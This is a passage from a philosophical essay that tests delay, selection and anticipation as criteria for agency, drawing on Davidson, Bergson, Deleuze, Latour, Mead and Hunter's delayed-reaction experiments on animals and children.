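# Delay, selection and anticipation as criteria for agency

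## Acting and passing something on

Agency is the capacity to act, and an agent is anything that has it. Philosophers have studied agency mostly in human beings, who do things on purpose and can usually give a reason for them. But people also speak of animals, cells, companies and computer programs as acting, and philosophers disagree about which of these literally act. One approach to this disagreement starts by comparing a telephone cable with a person. The cable receives a signal and delivers it at the far end. The person who receives the message may answer at once, throw it away, or think about it for a week and then sell their house. The person seems to add something that was not in the message, rather than just passing it on as the cable does.

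One explanation of the difference is that the person can delay their response, has several responses to choose from, and responds according to what they expect to happen as a result. The general version of this explanation is that a system is an agent if and only if it responds with delay, selection and anticipation. A system whose output merely continues or re-encodes what it received is a transmitter.

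### Two senses of "agent"

The word "agent" is older than this debate and has a much wider meaning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency*, its first recorded use in English is in a 1471 treatise on alchemy, where it means a force that can act on matter. Chemists still use it this way when they call something a bleaching agent. In this broad sense an agent is anything that causes a change, and agency, as Markus Schlosser writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, is virtually everywhere. Ferrero's *An Introduction to the Philosophy of Agency* (2022) makes the same point against the common definition of agency as the power to "make things happen". The sun makes sunburn happen, and vinegar makes milk curdle.

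The broad sense has serious defenders today. New materialism, a recent philosophical movement, attributes causal power to matter itself and treats agency as something that happens across a whole arrangement of people and things, rather than belonging to any one of them. In *Can Artificial Agents Act?* (2024), Striano is sympathetic to this view because it separates agency from intelligence and intention, but he argues that if the parts have no causal powers of their own, it becomes hard to explain how action changes anything. A simpler difficulty is that the broad sense removes the contrast between the cable and the person, since the cable makes a bell ring at the far end and so counts as an agent too.

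In the narrow sense, only things that perform intentional actions are agents. The modern form of this view comes largely from two twentieth-century philosophers, Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson. A 1971 essay in Davidson's *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001) opens with the events of one morning. The sound of a violin wakes him. He gets up, shaves, turns off a light in the hall, stumbles on the edge of a rug, and spills his coffee while fumbling for the newspaper. Shaving is something he did, whereas waking and stumbling happened to him. Grammar doesn't distinguish the two kinds of event, because "I danced" and "I swooned" have the same form. Often the verb doesn't distinguish them either. "He spilled the coffee" is true if a man spills it on purpose, if he tips out the cup on purpose believing it holds tea, or if somebody jiggles his hand, but in the last case the spilling is not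 his action.

Davidson answers that an event is a person's action if the person did it intentionally under at least one true description. The man who took his coffee for tea did not intentionally spill coffee, but he intentionally spilled what was in the cup, and the two spillings are the same event. Likewise, if a naval officer torpedoes and sinks the *Bismarck* believing it is the *Tirpitz*, sinking the *Bismarck* is the officer's action. Even a mistake can be an action, since someone who misreads a sign is intentionally reading it.

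### The standard account of action

All this explains action in terms of intention, so intention needs explaining too. Davidson had tried to do this in 1963. He argued that when a person does something for a reason, the reason has two parts: a "pro attitude" towards actions of a certain kind (a desire, a sense of duty, a passing whim) and a belief that this action is of that kind. He called the pair the primary reason. Someone who wants the light on, and believes that flipping the switch will turn it on, has a primary reason to flip the switch. If the flip also alerts a prowler outside, there is still only one action, but the primary reason explains it as turning on the light, not as alerting the prowler.

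Davidson's further claim that the primary reason causes the action made the theory famous and controversial. Many philosophers at the time thought that a reason explains an action by making sense of it, and that causes belong to a different sort of explanation. Davidson replied that making sense of an action is not enough to explain it, because a person can have a reason for an action and perform it, but not for that reason. In a case adapted from one of his examples, James wants to please his mother and knows that going to church would please her, but he goes for the music. His wish to please her would make perfect sense of his going, but it plays no part in bringing it about. Davidson saw no way to account for the "because" in "he went because of the music" except as the ordinary "because" of cause and effect.

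On the standard account, then, an action is an event that the agent's beliefs and desires cause in the right way. (Later versions add intentions, which most philosophers of action no longer think reducible to beliefs and desires.) Davidson's example of a climber shows why the phrase "in the right way" is needed. The climber is holding another man on a rope, and he wants to be rid of the weight and danger and believes he could be if he loosened his grip. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief have caused the very movement they would justify, but he has not acted. One group of proposals requires that a different intention would have produced a correspondingly different movement. Nerves clearly fail that requirement, but there is still no standard solution, according to the notes to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry.

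Davidson observed that causation explains very well why the results of an action can be attributed to the person who acted. Someone who puts poison in a grapefruit has killed the man who eats it, because the poisoning caused the death. Causation is less help in explaining actions such as moving a finger, which a person performs without first performing another action that causes them. In the introduction to his collected essays, Davidson wrote that the request for an analysis of agency "goes unanswered".

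The standard account is still the leading one for human beings, but it is harder to apply to simpler organisms. To find out whether a bacterium acts, one would first have to find out whether it has beliefs and desires, which is at least as hard. Davidson thought that only creatures with language have such attitudes, which excludes every animal except humans. Others would attribute them to an animal whenever they best explain its behaviour, but the best explanation can be hard to identify. The philosopher Kim Sterelny has pointed out that drives, which need not represent anything, sometimes explain behaviour as well as desires do.

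Views differ even more about machines. Daniel Dennett's instrumentalist view is that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it yields good predictions, and on that view there is no obvious reason to deny that a chess program wants to win. Realists also require the program to have internal states with the right contents, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls it "far from obvious" whether artificial systems have any. The two sides can agree completely about what an action is and still reach opposite conclusions about the program, because they disagree about what belief is, which the theory of action does not settle.

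A defender can answer that the standard account only ever covered intentional agency, and that simpler kinds may exist beside it. This is a fair answer to the charge that the theory is too demanding, but it leaves the theory with no account of the simpler kinds. In *Agency*, Pacherie (2026) regards this as a general drawback of the tradition, since those who start from human intentional action find it difficult to give a positive account of anything more elementary. Other accounts start with the simpler kinds. In *Defining Agency* (2009), for example, Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues look for minimal agency in the way a living thing regulates its exchanges with its surroundings.

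Ferrero declines to define agency and leaves open which organisms and artefacts have it, but he thinks it requires some kind of purposiveness. An agent with a goal adjusts when something gets in the way and stops when it reaches the goal. Ferrero notes that a physical system drifting towards equilibrium can appear to do the same. A marble in a bowl, for example, returns to the bottom however often someone pushes it up the side. If the marble is not to count as an agent, agency must involve more than persisting and stopping, but beliefs and desires would be a very demanding requirement to add.

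### The criterion

Delay, selection and anticipation are an attempt to add less demanding criteria for agency. None of the three is defined in terms of language, consciousness or life, so one can look for them in a cell or a circuit as well as in a person.

Delay is an interval in which a system has received a stimulus and nothing has yet fixed its response. A slow fuse that burns for ten minutes does not meet this definition, because lighting it already fixed the explosion. Selection is a process inside the system that settles which of several available responses occurs, and doing nothing can be one of them. Emptywheel's *Free Will Agency and Evolution* (2023) quotes the psychologist Michael Tomasello, who requires something similar before he attributes agency to an animal. The animal must go beyond a one-to-one mapping between perception and action, and be able to choose among actions or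 refrain from acting. Anticipation means that present behaviour depends on a model or expectation of what will happen later. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the neuroscientist Marc Jeannerod held that an organism cannot pursue goals of its own without internal models that predict the consequences of its actions.

The criterion is reconstructed from several authors, none of whom states all of it. In a passage that Watson quotes in *The new Bergsonism*, Gilles Deleuze reads Henri Bergson as saying that the brain opens an interval between a movement received and a movement carried out, in which several reactions are possible. George Herbert Mead comes nearest to the full set in *Mind Self and Society*, where delay, selection and foresight appear together, but as marks of intelligent conduct rather than agency. He contrasts intelligent conduct with reflex, instinct and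 habit. Someone who drives home by a familiar route while thinking about dinner is acting out of habit, and most people would still say that she is acting. Using Mead's marks as criteria for agency therefore needs its own defence.

The phrase "if, and only if" combines four claims that can fail separately. Three are claims of necessity: every agent responds with delay, every agent responds with selection, and every agent responds with anticipation. A single genuine agent that lacks one of these features would refute the corresponding claim. An agent that never delays, for example, would refute the claim about delay but not the claims about selection and anticipation. The fourth claim is that the three features together are sufficient, so that anything with all of them is an agent. A counterexample to this claim would be a system that has all three features but plainly does not act. Conditions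 can each be necessary without being sufficient together. Fuel and air are both necessary for a fire, for example, but they do not produce one without heat.

The necessity claims may also depend on one another. If selecting among responses always takes time, then anything that selects also delays, and delay is redundant as a separate condition. A single condition might even be enough to define agency. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) comes close to this view, since it defines an agent by its ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of its actions, meaning models of what would happen if it acted in different ways. On such a view, anticipation is what makes something an agent, and delay and selection matter only insofar as anticipation requires them.

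The climber shows that delay, selection and anticipation are not sufficient for agency if they only have to be present somewhere in the story. He had time and alternatives, and his expectation of what would follow from a looser grip affected what his hand did, so he would wrongly pass the test. The natural repair is to require that the three features work together in one response, with the expectation affecting the movement by way of a selection made during the delay. The climber would then fail the test, because his expectation affected his grip through his nerves and bypassed selection. There is a real worry that this requirement cannot be made exact, or that "by way of" just reintroduces "in the right way" under another name.

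The criterion can also apply either to a system or to what it does on a particular occasion. Ferrero points out that agency is a capacity, which a person keeps while unconscious and does not exercise when an arm moves in a spasm. Showing that a system can respond with delay, selection and anticipation therefore doesn't establish that it did so in a given case.

The criterion still raises questions about two parts of the standard account, belief and desire. An expectation looks rather like a belief, and if anticipation requires a full-blown belief, the old dispute about bacteria and programs returns as a dispute about what counts as anticipation. None of the three conditions refers to wanting. A system could foresee the results of each possible action and choose among them by a rule that favours none. Davidson's pro attitudes have no obvious counterpart in the criterion, unless selecting already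 involves a preference.

### The test cases

Ten cases are used to test the criterion. Nearly everyone has a firm opinion about some of them, such as the cable and the mousetrap, so a strange result there would count against the criterion. People disagree about the bacterium and the language model, and cases like these are the reason to want a criterion.

- A cable: a signal enters at one end and leaves, slightly weaker, at the other.
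- A recording played back later: a machine stores a voice today, and the voice comes out of a loudspeaker next year when someone presses a button.
- A mousetrap: a catch holds back a spring until something touches the bait.
- A thermostat: a switch turns the heating on when the room is colder than a set temperature and off when it is warmer.
- A knee jerk: a doctor taps the tendon below the kneecap and the leg kicks, through a loop of nerves that runs by way of the spinal cord.
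- A bacterium: a single cell swims in straight runs broken by random tumbles, and tumbles less often while the concentration of food is rising.
- A roulette wheel: the croupier spins the wheel, and the ball ends up in one of 37 or 38 pockets that nobody could have predicted.
- A batsman facing a fast ball: the ball reaches him in about half a second, and he has to begin his stroke well before it arrives.
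- A chess program: a computer works through possible moves and the replies to them, scores the resulting positions, and plays the move with the best score.
- A language model: a neural network takes in text and yields probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word), and a further step picks one and adds it to the text.

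## New action instead of transmission

In *Matter and Memory* (1896), Bergson drew a contrast much like the one between the cable and the person, but he grouped every living body with the person and the rest of the material world with the cable. The first chapter sets aside all theories of matter and mind and starts from whatever appears, which Bergson calls an "image". An image goes on existing when nobody perceives it, so it isn't a mental picture, and nerves and brains are images too. The philosopher Gilles Deleuze (1981), lecturing on the book, stressed that for Bergson even an eye is just one image among others, so images don't need a spectator.

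Bergson holds that all images act and react on one another according to constant laws. Someone who knew these laws completely could probably calculate what each image will do next, so he concludes that their future is already contained in their present and adds nothing new. A material object must act through each of its points on all the points of all other images, transmit everything it receives, and meet every action with an equal and opposite reaction. It is "merely a road" along which changes travel through the universe. It doesn't need to explore its surroundings or try out several actions, because the necessary action will happen automatically when the time comes. This is true even when the action is delayed, as with a slow fuse, which still only transmits what it receives.

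Bergson knows one image, his own body, from the inside as well as from the outside. He feels what he calls affections, such as pain, and finds that they always come between a stimulus he has received and a movement he is about to make. Each seems to prompt him to act while leaving him free to wait or do nothing. He also notices that he is conscious when he takes the initiative, and that consciousness fades as an activity becomes automatic. He thinks that either these appearances are deceptive, or the resulting act adds something new to the universe that nobody could have deduced from what came before it.

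Bergson then announces, without argument, that he will hold to the appearances. He writes cautiously that everything happens "as if" nothing really new could come about except through bodies like his, and that his body differs from other images "perhaps" only in that it appears to choose, within limits, how it gives back the movement it receives. Much of the chapter depends on this decision, because he goes on to take the indetermination of living bodies as given and deduces perception from it. This will not persuade someone who thinks the feeling of having options is an illusion, because that feeling is most of his evidence.

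The deduction makes perception a kind of subtraction. Living bodies are "centres of indetermination", which let through the influences that don't concern them and stop the ones that do. A body perceives the influences it stops. Bergson compares this to a ray of light that hits a surface at an angle where it can't pass through and is reflected. In one sense, he says, any unconscious speck of matter "perceives" far more than a person does, since it registers influences from everywhere. Perception therefore adds nothing to the world, and if a living body contributes something new, it must do so by acting.

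### The brain as a telephone exchange

To explain how a body could choose, Bergson compares two routes through the nervous system. In a reflex, a disturbance travels along a sensory nerve to the spinal cord, which sends it straight back along a motor nerve to contract a muscle. In voluntary action, the disturbance first goes up to the brain and then comes down to the same motor cells in the cord. Bergson argues that this detour lets one disturbance reach many different motor mechanisms, through the cells of the cortex that lie between the incoming and outgoing nerves. The more of these cells an animal has, and the more ways they can connect, the more paths are open to a single stimulus.

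The brain is like a central telephone exchange, which can put a call through or keep it waiting. Sometimes it conducts a disturbance to one chosen organ. At other times it opens all the motor paths at once, and the disturbance spreads out and dissipates in many reactions that barely begin. Hesitation is presumably an example.

Bergson insists that the brain and the spinal cord differ only in degree. Both conduct, coordinate or inhibit movements, and the brain merely does so in a more complicated way. He grants that automatic and voluntary activity differ radically in higher vertebrates, but denies that the brain needs a different kind of function to produce this difference. A criterion of agency that contains the phrase "if, and only if" has to sort systems into two groups, and it can do so despite the difference of degree by setting a threshold. Adding one junction to a railway line makes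 it only slightly more complicated, but allows a train to reach two different places. Selection likewise needs at least two available responses, so a reflex arc with a single outcome can't select, however much it has in common with the brain.

Bergson connects this freedom with the senses. The simplest organisms have to touch a thing before it affects them, and by then they can hardly delay their reaction. Their organs often sense and act at the same time, as the tube feet of starfish and the stinging cells of jellyfish do. An animal that can see and hear notices a threat while it is still far away, so it has time before any harm comes. Bergson states as a law that perception is "master of space in the exact measure in which action is master of time". One could estimate in advance how many things an animal perceives, and how far away they are, from how much freedom it has in its reactions.

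The word "exact" is too strong. A lamp with a motion sensor can detect a visitor ten metres away and turn on immediately. People blink, usually involuntarily, when they see something flying towards their face. Bergson could answer that his law is about conscious perception, which the lamp lacks and the blink barely involves. He does say that a fixed habit diminishes perception, because a ready-made response leaves no question about what to do. But if every automatic reaction to a distant object counts as involving little perception, the law risks being true by definition. His examples support the weaker claim that sensing things at a distance gives an animal time, but they don't show that the animal uses that time to select.

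### Deleuze's interval

In *Sur L’image-mouvement, Leçons bergsoniennes sur le cinéma*, Deleuze (1982) retells Bergson's chapter to his students. In his account, matter has nothing hidden in it, so Bergson may not explain living things by introducing a soul or a consciousness. He must explain them through movement, and the only thing he asks for is a delay. In most images, the action undergone continues immediately as a reaction, but in a few there is an interval between the two. Deleuze proposes to reserve the word "action", in its proper sense, for reactions that come after such an interval. He thinks this is a good definition because it defines action in terms of time.

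Deleuze's wording of this definition in the lecture excludes only reactions that follow *immediately* from the action undergone. On a literal reading, it doesn't exclude an explosion at the end of a ten-minute fuse, because the explosion doesn't follow immediately from the match. The definition could be mistaken for a stronger requirement, that an action proper is something nobody could get by simply prolonging the stimulus.

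Deleuze could reply that the fuse has no real interval, since each piece lights the next without a gap. But then the brain has no interval either, because it also conducts excitation continuously. In the same lecture, he explains the brain's delay as a detour in which the excitation climbs to the cortex and comes down again, and he says all of this is pure movement.

The stronger requirement solves the problem, but it makes the delay less important. The brain then differs from the fuse because its detour has branches, so the stimulus alone doesn't determine where the disturbance comes out. Bergson had already made this point, since his exchange selects as well as delays, and Deleuze makes it too in the passage that Watson quotes. The definition in the lecture is best read as one stage of an account that Deleuze builds up one element at a time. According to its editors, Deleuze's *Seminar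 on Cinema* (1982) covers this material less concisely than chapter 4 of *The Movement-Image*, the first of his two books on film.

### How a mere conductor could do something new

Bergson's comparison of the brain to a telephone exchange makes a tension in his account clear. He says that the brain "adds nothing to what it receives", and later that the nervous system is a "mere conductor", but he also says that the body exercises a genuine and therefore new action on the things around it. If the nervous system only passes along the movement the body takes in, it is hard to see where anything new could come from.

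Part of the answer is that the two claims have different targets. When Bergson says that the brain adds nothing, he is arguing against the view that it makes a picture of the world out of vibrations in the nerves. He finds this absurd because the brain is a small part of the material world, and a part can't produce the whole. His denial that the brain adds representations leaves open whether it affects what happens next, just as a telephone exchange can determine which telephone rings without adding a word to the call.

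A simultaneous interpreter is clearly doing something when she translates a speech, even though a good interpreter adds nothing to it and her output would count as mere transmission by the standard of the cable. She could have stopped or softened an insult at any point. An action can therefore be new because this output occurred when others were available, even if the content of the output is not new.

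But this isn't enough for Bergson. In most telephone exchanges of the 1890s, an operator made the connections at a switchboard. If the brain corresponds to the whole exchange, including the operator, then some process in the brain determines which connection is made, and a physiologist could in principle trace it. The response would be new relative to the stimulus but not to the universe. If the operator is something beyond the brain, then describing the nervous system as only a conductor leaves out the most important part.

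Bergson leans towards the second option. Scientists can study the nervous elements, he writes, but the indetermination "escapes experiment and calculation". He also thinks that memory, which he leaves out of the opening chapter for simplicity, does not depend only on the state of the brain. The exchange therefore explains how a free choice could take effect through a body made of ordinary matter, but it gives no reason to think that free choices exist. For that, Bergson still relies on his initial decision to trust the appearances.

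### Four senses of "new"

Much of the difficulty comes from the word "new", which can mean at least four things when people apply it to a response:

- Unpredictable in principle: even someone with complete knowledge of the laws of nature and of the present state of the world could not calculate it.
- Not fixed by the present input: the same input could have produced a different response, because something else, such as the system's internal state, also matters.
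- Transformed: it differs from what came in by more than a re-encoding.
- Powered from the system's own store: the energy for it comes from the system and not from the input.

Determinism is the view that the laws of nature and the past together fix everything that happens. The table applies each sense of "new" to three of the test cases and shows whether anything could be new in that sense if determinism were true.

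| Sense of "new" | Cable | Mousetrap | Knee jerk | Possible under determinism? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable in principle | No | No | No | No |
| Not fixed by the present input | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Transformed | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Powered from its own store | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Bergson calls an action new if it is unpredictable in principle. If determinism is true, nothing is new in this sense, and the person who decides to sell their house fails the criterion just as the cable does. If determinism is false, things that are not agents may meet it. On the usual interpretation of quantum mechanics, nobody could predict even in principle when a particular radioactive atom will decay, so the next click of a Geiger counter would be new, but a Geiger counter is not an agent. A roulette wheel is a weaker counterexample because, for all anyone knows, it is unpredictable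 only in practice. A friend who always keeps her promises is very predictable, yet she acts each time she keeps one, so unpredictability in principle seems to have little to do with what separates her from a cable.

Dependence on more than the present input is a better criterion. It is compatible with determinism, which holds that the input and everything else together fix the response. But it is very easy to meet. Even a mousetrap responds according to its internal state, since touching the bait releases the spring only if the trap is set. The knee jerk also depends on more than the tap. When doctors can't get a clear kick, they ask the patient to hook their fingers together and pull, and the same tap then usually produces a bigger kick.

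It is also unclear how much should count as input. When someone plays back the recorded voice, pressing the button doesn't determine the words, so the output is new relative to the press, although it only repeats a sound the machine received last year. To exclude the recording, one has to count that earlier sound as input. But if past inputs count, then presumably so do a person's upbringing and everything they have ever read. The further back one goes, the less there is inside the person that didn't come from outside. Whether a response is new in this sense therefore depends on where one draws the system's boundary and how much of its history one includes, and a defender of the criterion has to justify both choices.

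If a response counts as new because it transforms its input, we need a way to distinguish transforming from re-encoding. One test is whether someone who knew the rule could recover the input from the output. A cipher machine only re-encodes a message, because anyone with the key can recover it. A telephone cable also only re-encodes its input, apart from some noise. Nobody could tell from the snap of a mousetrap whether a mouse or a pencil touched the bait, so the trap has transformed its input. A meat grinder does too, since nobody could reconstruct the joint of beef from the mince. But a meat grinder doesn't act, so transformation isn't enough for action. It isn't necessary either, because an interpreter acts even though a listener who knows both languages could recover most of the speech from her translation.

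The remaining sense concerns energy. A plain cable delivers a weaker signal than it received, because the input supplies all the power. In the mousetrap and the knee-jerk reflex, the input is only a trigger. The mouse's nudge supplies almost none of the energy that brings down the bar, and the leg's kick is powered by chemical fuel in the thigh muscle, not by the doctor's hammer. Bergson describes the material universe as a place where effects are always in proportion to their causes. The mousetrap is a simple counterexample if one takes this literally, because it is lifeless and perfectly calculable, yet a tiny cause has a large effect in it. So an effect can be calculable without being proportional to its cause, and a disproportionate response to a stimulus does not indicate life.

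Adding energy is not a sign of agency either. Engineers install powered amplifiers along very long cables, and turning them on doesn't make the cable an agent. The mousetrap's energy came from the person who pulled back the spring, but the energy in the patient's leg also came from outside, in food. If there is a difference, it is that the patient got their own food, which is a fact about how living things keep themselves going rather than about any single response.

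Bergson thought it an illusion to picture a person's power of movement as a reservoir from which movements flow at will, always the same whatever prompted them. Someone who loses their sight can still make all the movements they made before, but the objects around them give them far fewer occasions to do so, and Bergson concludes that their activity really has diminished. He was writing about a store of movements, but his warning also applies to a store of energy, because knowing what a store contains doesn't explain why some of it is released at a particular moment and in a particular direction.

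The mousetrap's snap and the knee jerk therefore count as new actions in every sense compatible with determinism, but neither the trap nor the reflex is an agent. A system can do more than transmit without being an agent, so the contrast between a cable and a person is not enough by itself to identify agents. Delay, selection and anticipation are better criteria because the mousetrap meets none of them. A trap can stay set for weeks, but that wait comes before the stimulus, not between the stimulus and the response. The snap is already fixed when something touches the bait, so the trap has no other response to select, and only the person who set it expected a mouse.

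In the knee jerk, the kick follows the tap within a small fraction of a second, through a loop that doesn't depend on any decision by the patient. Even if she expects the kick, her expectation doesn't select it. She could also feel the tap and kick on purpose. That movement might look the same to the doctor, but it would start later, and she could have kept her leg still. This is Davidson's contrast between what a person does and what happens to them, and the criterion classifies both kicks as most people would. This gives the criterion only limited support, because the trap and the reflex lack all three features and so can't show which of them matters.

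### Latour's mediators

In *Reassembling the Social*, the French sociologist Bruno Latour (2005) draws a distinction that at first looks like the one between transmitters and agents. An *intermediary* transports meaning or force without transforming it, so anyone who knows what goes in knows what comes out. A *mediator* transforms, distorts or modifies what it carries, so one can never predict its output well from its input. In Latour's example, silk clothing is an intermediary if it merely expresses a difference between social classes that would exist anyway, but a mediator if that difference might not have existed without the feel and shine that distinguish silk from nylon.

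The same thing can be an intermediary one day and a mediator the next. A working computer is a complicated intermediary, but it may become a mediator when it breaks down. An ordinary conversation can be a long chain of mediators, in which passions and opinions change direction at every turn, while a panel of distinguished academics may be an intermediary that simply approves a decision made elsewhere. Latour thinks that mediators are the norm, and that somebody has to work to keep the rare intermediary faithful.

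An intermediary is more or less a transmitter, but a mediator is far from being an agent. The broken computer has gone from intermediary to mediator by becoming less predictable, but nobody would think the crash had made it better at acting. Rust in a water pipe also alters what passes through in ways that are hard to foresee. Altering the input unpredictably can't be enough for agency, because things can start doing that just by breaking down or decaying.

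Latour's definition of an actor is wider still. He counts anything that changes a state of affairs by making a difference, and his test is whether someone else's action would go differently without it. Hitting a nail with a hammer is a different activity from hitting it without one, so the hammer is an actor, and so are kettles, baskets, shopping lists and speed bumps. The cable is an actor too, even though it transforms almost nothing. Latour says there are many possibilities between fully determining an action and having no part in it, such as allowing, encouraging, suggesting or blocking it, so he doesn't claim that the hammer forces anyone to hit the nail. He wants to give objects a kind of agency that is more open than ordinary natural causation but does more than carry the meanings people project onto them.

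Counting everything that makes a difference as an actor admits far too much, as the broad sense of "agent" does. After a burglary, the burglar, the crowbar, the weak window frame and the broken street lamp have all made a difference. A court has to find out which of them acted in a sense that the others didn't, so it doesn't help to say that they all acted. Latour's list of verbs doesn't restore the distinction either, since a burglar can also allow or encourage things.

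Latour's definition makes the list of actors very long, and he wants it to be long because of a problem in sociology. Sociologists often explain why power and inequality last by the force of "society", but they need to explain why social ties last in the first place. He contrasts humans with the baboons Shirley Strum studied, which have almost nothing except social skills to hold their groups together and so must constantly repair their relationships. People can rely on things that don't sleep and connections that don't break down, which lets power last longer and reach further. A sociologist who assumes from the start that only humans with intentions can act will leave these things out, and will then have to credit society with a mysterious power to sustain itself. Latour would rather find out by investigation who and what took part.

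This is a good reason for sociologists to pay attention to locks and filing cabinets. It doesn't show that a lock acts in the same sense as the person who turns the key, but the sociological argument doesn't depend on that claim. Someone who defends the narrow sense of agency can agree that locks have kept some families rich for centuries. Latour rejects the idea that objects do things "instead" of human actors.

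## Delay between stimulus and response

A person who receives a letter can leave it on the table for a week with the answer still undecided, whereas a mousetrap can't delay its snap. George Herbert Mead argued in section 13 of *Mind Self and Society* (published posthumously in 1934) that intelligent conduct is impossible without this kind of delay.

### Mead's argument

Laid out in steps, the argument is this:

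1. To control one's conduct intelligently is to select one response from several alternatives.
2. Selecting means organising the alternatives and testing them before carrying one of them out.
3. If the stimulus forced some response at once, nobody could organise or test anything first.
4. Intelligent control of conduct therefore requires a delayed reaction.

The testing in the second step happens inside the nervous system, which Mead thinks can begin several responses to an object without completing any. Someone who shouts a warning to a person in danger is himself ready to jump away but stays where he is. Mead identifies ideas with unfinished responses like this one. An idea of a future action is a response that a person tries out internally and then rejects, so ideas are "simply what we do not do".

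Mead also believed that nobody could predict a living thing's behaviour exactly, even with complete knowledge of its past. The argument for delay requires only that the stimulus by itself doesn't force a response, which a determinist can accept.

Mead's argument about delay depends on an unstated assumption that the selecting happens after the stimulus. One of his own examples casts doubt on this. A woman at the theatre reads a notice in the programme about the nearest fire exit and works out what she would do. If a fire starts an hour later, she can leave immediately. She has behaved at least as intelligently as the man beside her who starts thinking when he smells smoke, but she selected her response before the stimulus. Mead uses the example to show how people pick out and order their responses, and doesn't discuss what it implies for delay.

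For Mead, the driver who thinks about dinner on her way home is a common case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *George Herbert Mead*, he and John Dewey thought that people mostly engage with the world through habit and reflect only when a problem comes up. If delay were a condition of agency, most of what people do would not be action.

Mead's requirements for reflection are stricter still. He holds that only self-conscious beings can reflect, and that language makes reflection possible. To control a response, a person has to single out the feature of the situation that calls for it and keep their attention there. A bloodhound can follow a scent far better than any detective, but it can't indicate to another dog which scent it is following, as a detective agency can when it tells a detective what to look for. People can indicate things through speech, according to the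 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, because they hear their own words much as other people do, and so call up in themselves the response they expect from others. On this view, a raccoon would lack reflective intelligence however long it hesitated.

Yet Mead ends the same section by giving purpose a bodily basis that is "not fundamentally nor necessarily conscious". On his account, different ways of completing an act are present in the nervous system as physical readiness, and they affect what the body is doing now. It isn't obvious why only a creature with language could be ready in several ways at once. Mead may have meant that purpose needs only a nervous system while reflection also needs language, but he doesn't say so explicitly.

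It is risky to press such points hard because of how the text was put together. Mead never published a monograph, and the editor, Charles Morris, compiled this one mainly from a stenographer's transcript of a 1928 lecture course, with additions from student notes and manuscripts. Morris also added wording of his own, including the phrase "social behaviorism" in the first paragraph of section 13. Still, the claim that intelligence requires delay appears several times within two pages, so it is unlikely to be an editor's mistake.

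### Distance between need and satisfaction

A note to the section adds that if the world were "right on top of us", we would have no time to deliberate and only one way of responding. Bergson had already connected distance with time to act. The philosopher Hans Jonas made distance the starting point of animal life in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966). A plant takes in water and minerals that already touch its roots. An animal usually has to travel to its food, so it must perceive the food from far away and keep wanting it until it gets there. For Jonas, perception spans the distance in space and desire spans the distance in time, and neither would be much use to a creature that couldn't move.

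Jonas's interval, which comes before satisfaction, is easy to confuse with Mead's, which comes before the reaction. A wolf that sees a deer may start running at once and not eat for an hour, and it spends that hour acting rather than holding back. Jonas therefore gives a reason to think that animals must be able to keep up an effort, which is different from being able to postpone one. Still, a wolf whose hunger lasts through the chase can change direction when the deer does, so the long interval contains many occasions for choosing. The length of the chase doesn't show whether the wolf chooses on any of them or just follows the deer.

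### Hunter's experiments

Two decades before Mead's book, the psychologist Walter Hunter tested how long animals can wait before acting on a signal that is no longer there (*The delayed reaction in animals and children*, 1913). He used a small chamber with glass sides and three food boxes, all at the same distance from it. Each animal first learned to go to whichever box was lit. Then Hunter shut it in the chamber, turned the light in one box on and off, and waited before letting the animal out. It got food if it went to the right box and could get an electric shock from a grill in the floor if it went to a wrong one. Hunter gradually lengthened the wait until the animal could no longer choose correctly. Children did a version of the same task.

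| Subject | Longest delay | Did they have to stay pointed at the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Rats | 10 seconds | Yes |
| Raccoons | 25 seconds | Usually |
| Dogs | 5 minutes | Yes |
| Children | 25 minutes | No |

A rat turned towards the light, held its body still in that position, and ran straight ahead when the door opened. Graham (1958), in *Walter Samuel Hunter*, describes this as the rat "following his nose". If it lost its position even for a moment, it might go into any of the three boxes. The same was true of dogs. But some raccoons could turn away or hear a loud noise and still go to the right box, and children could play during the delay and still choose correctly. Monkeys later proved able to do this too.

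Hunter concluded that something inside these animals stood in for the missing light, and he called it a symbolic process. Children who can talk might solve the task by telling themselves which box it was, but raccoons can't, and Hunter's daughter Thayer probably didn't. When he tested her in 1915 and 1916, between her thirteenth and sixteenth months, she also chose correctly after turning away, at an age when most children have only a few words. So bridging a delay doesn't seem to require much language, though Mead's kind of reflection may. The raccoon result is somewhat uncertain, because Hunter didn't fully rule out that the lamp had warmed the box or strengthened its smell.

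Hunter later devised a maze in which posture was no help. The animal kept returning to the same junction and had to turn right twice and then left twice, with nothing at the junction to show which turn came next. Graham reports that rats managed this with difficulty if at all, while children and some other animals could learn it. This fits the earlier finding that rats relied mostly on posture to remember during a delay.

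These results show that the length of a wait is a poor guide to what happens during it. The dogs waited for up to five minutes, twelve times as long as the raccoons, but they had to keep pointing at the box. The light had already set their direction, and opening the door released them. A raccoon that can look elsewhere for twenty seconds is at least free to do other things while it waits.

That freedom doesn't show that the raccoon had left its response undecided. It may have chosen the left-hand box as soon as the light came on and kept that choice in memory, as the dog kept its choice in its posture. Hunter's task rewards animals only for retaining an answer. An experimenter could test whether an animal can reconsider by moving the food during the delay while the animal watches. An animal that had only stored "go left" would go to the wrong place, while one that went to the new place would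 have changed its response before making it. The experimenter would still have to rule out that the animal had only replaced the stored direction with a new one.

### Storing and forwarding

Delay alone doesn't make something more than a transmitter. Machines can delay a response far longer than any raccoon can. A recorded voice may be played a year later, but the words were already fixed when the recording was made, and the person who presses the button decides whether anyone hears them.

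European Union law treats storage in a similar way. Under Article 4 of the Digital Services Act (2022), a company that carries other people's information over a network is a "mere conduit", and isn't liable for what the information contains, if it doesn't start the transmission, choose who receives it, or select or modify the information. The article allows storage along the way if it is automatic and temporary, serves only the transmission, and lasts no longer than the transmission reasonably needs. An internet provider is therefore still a conduit even though its equipment may hold part of an email for a few thousandths of a second while other traffic goes first.

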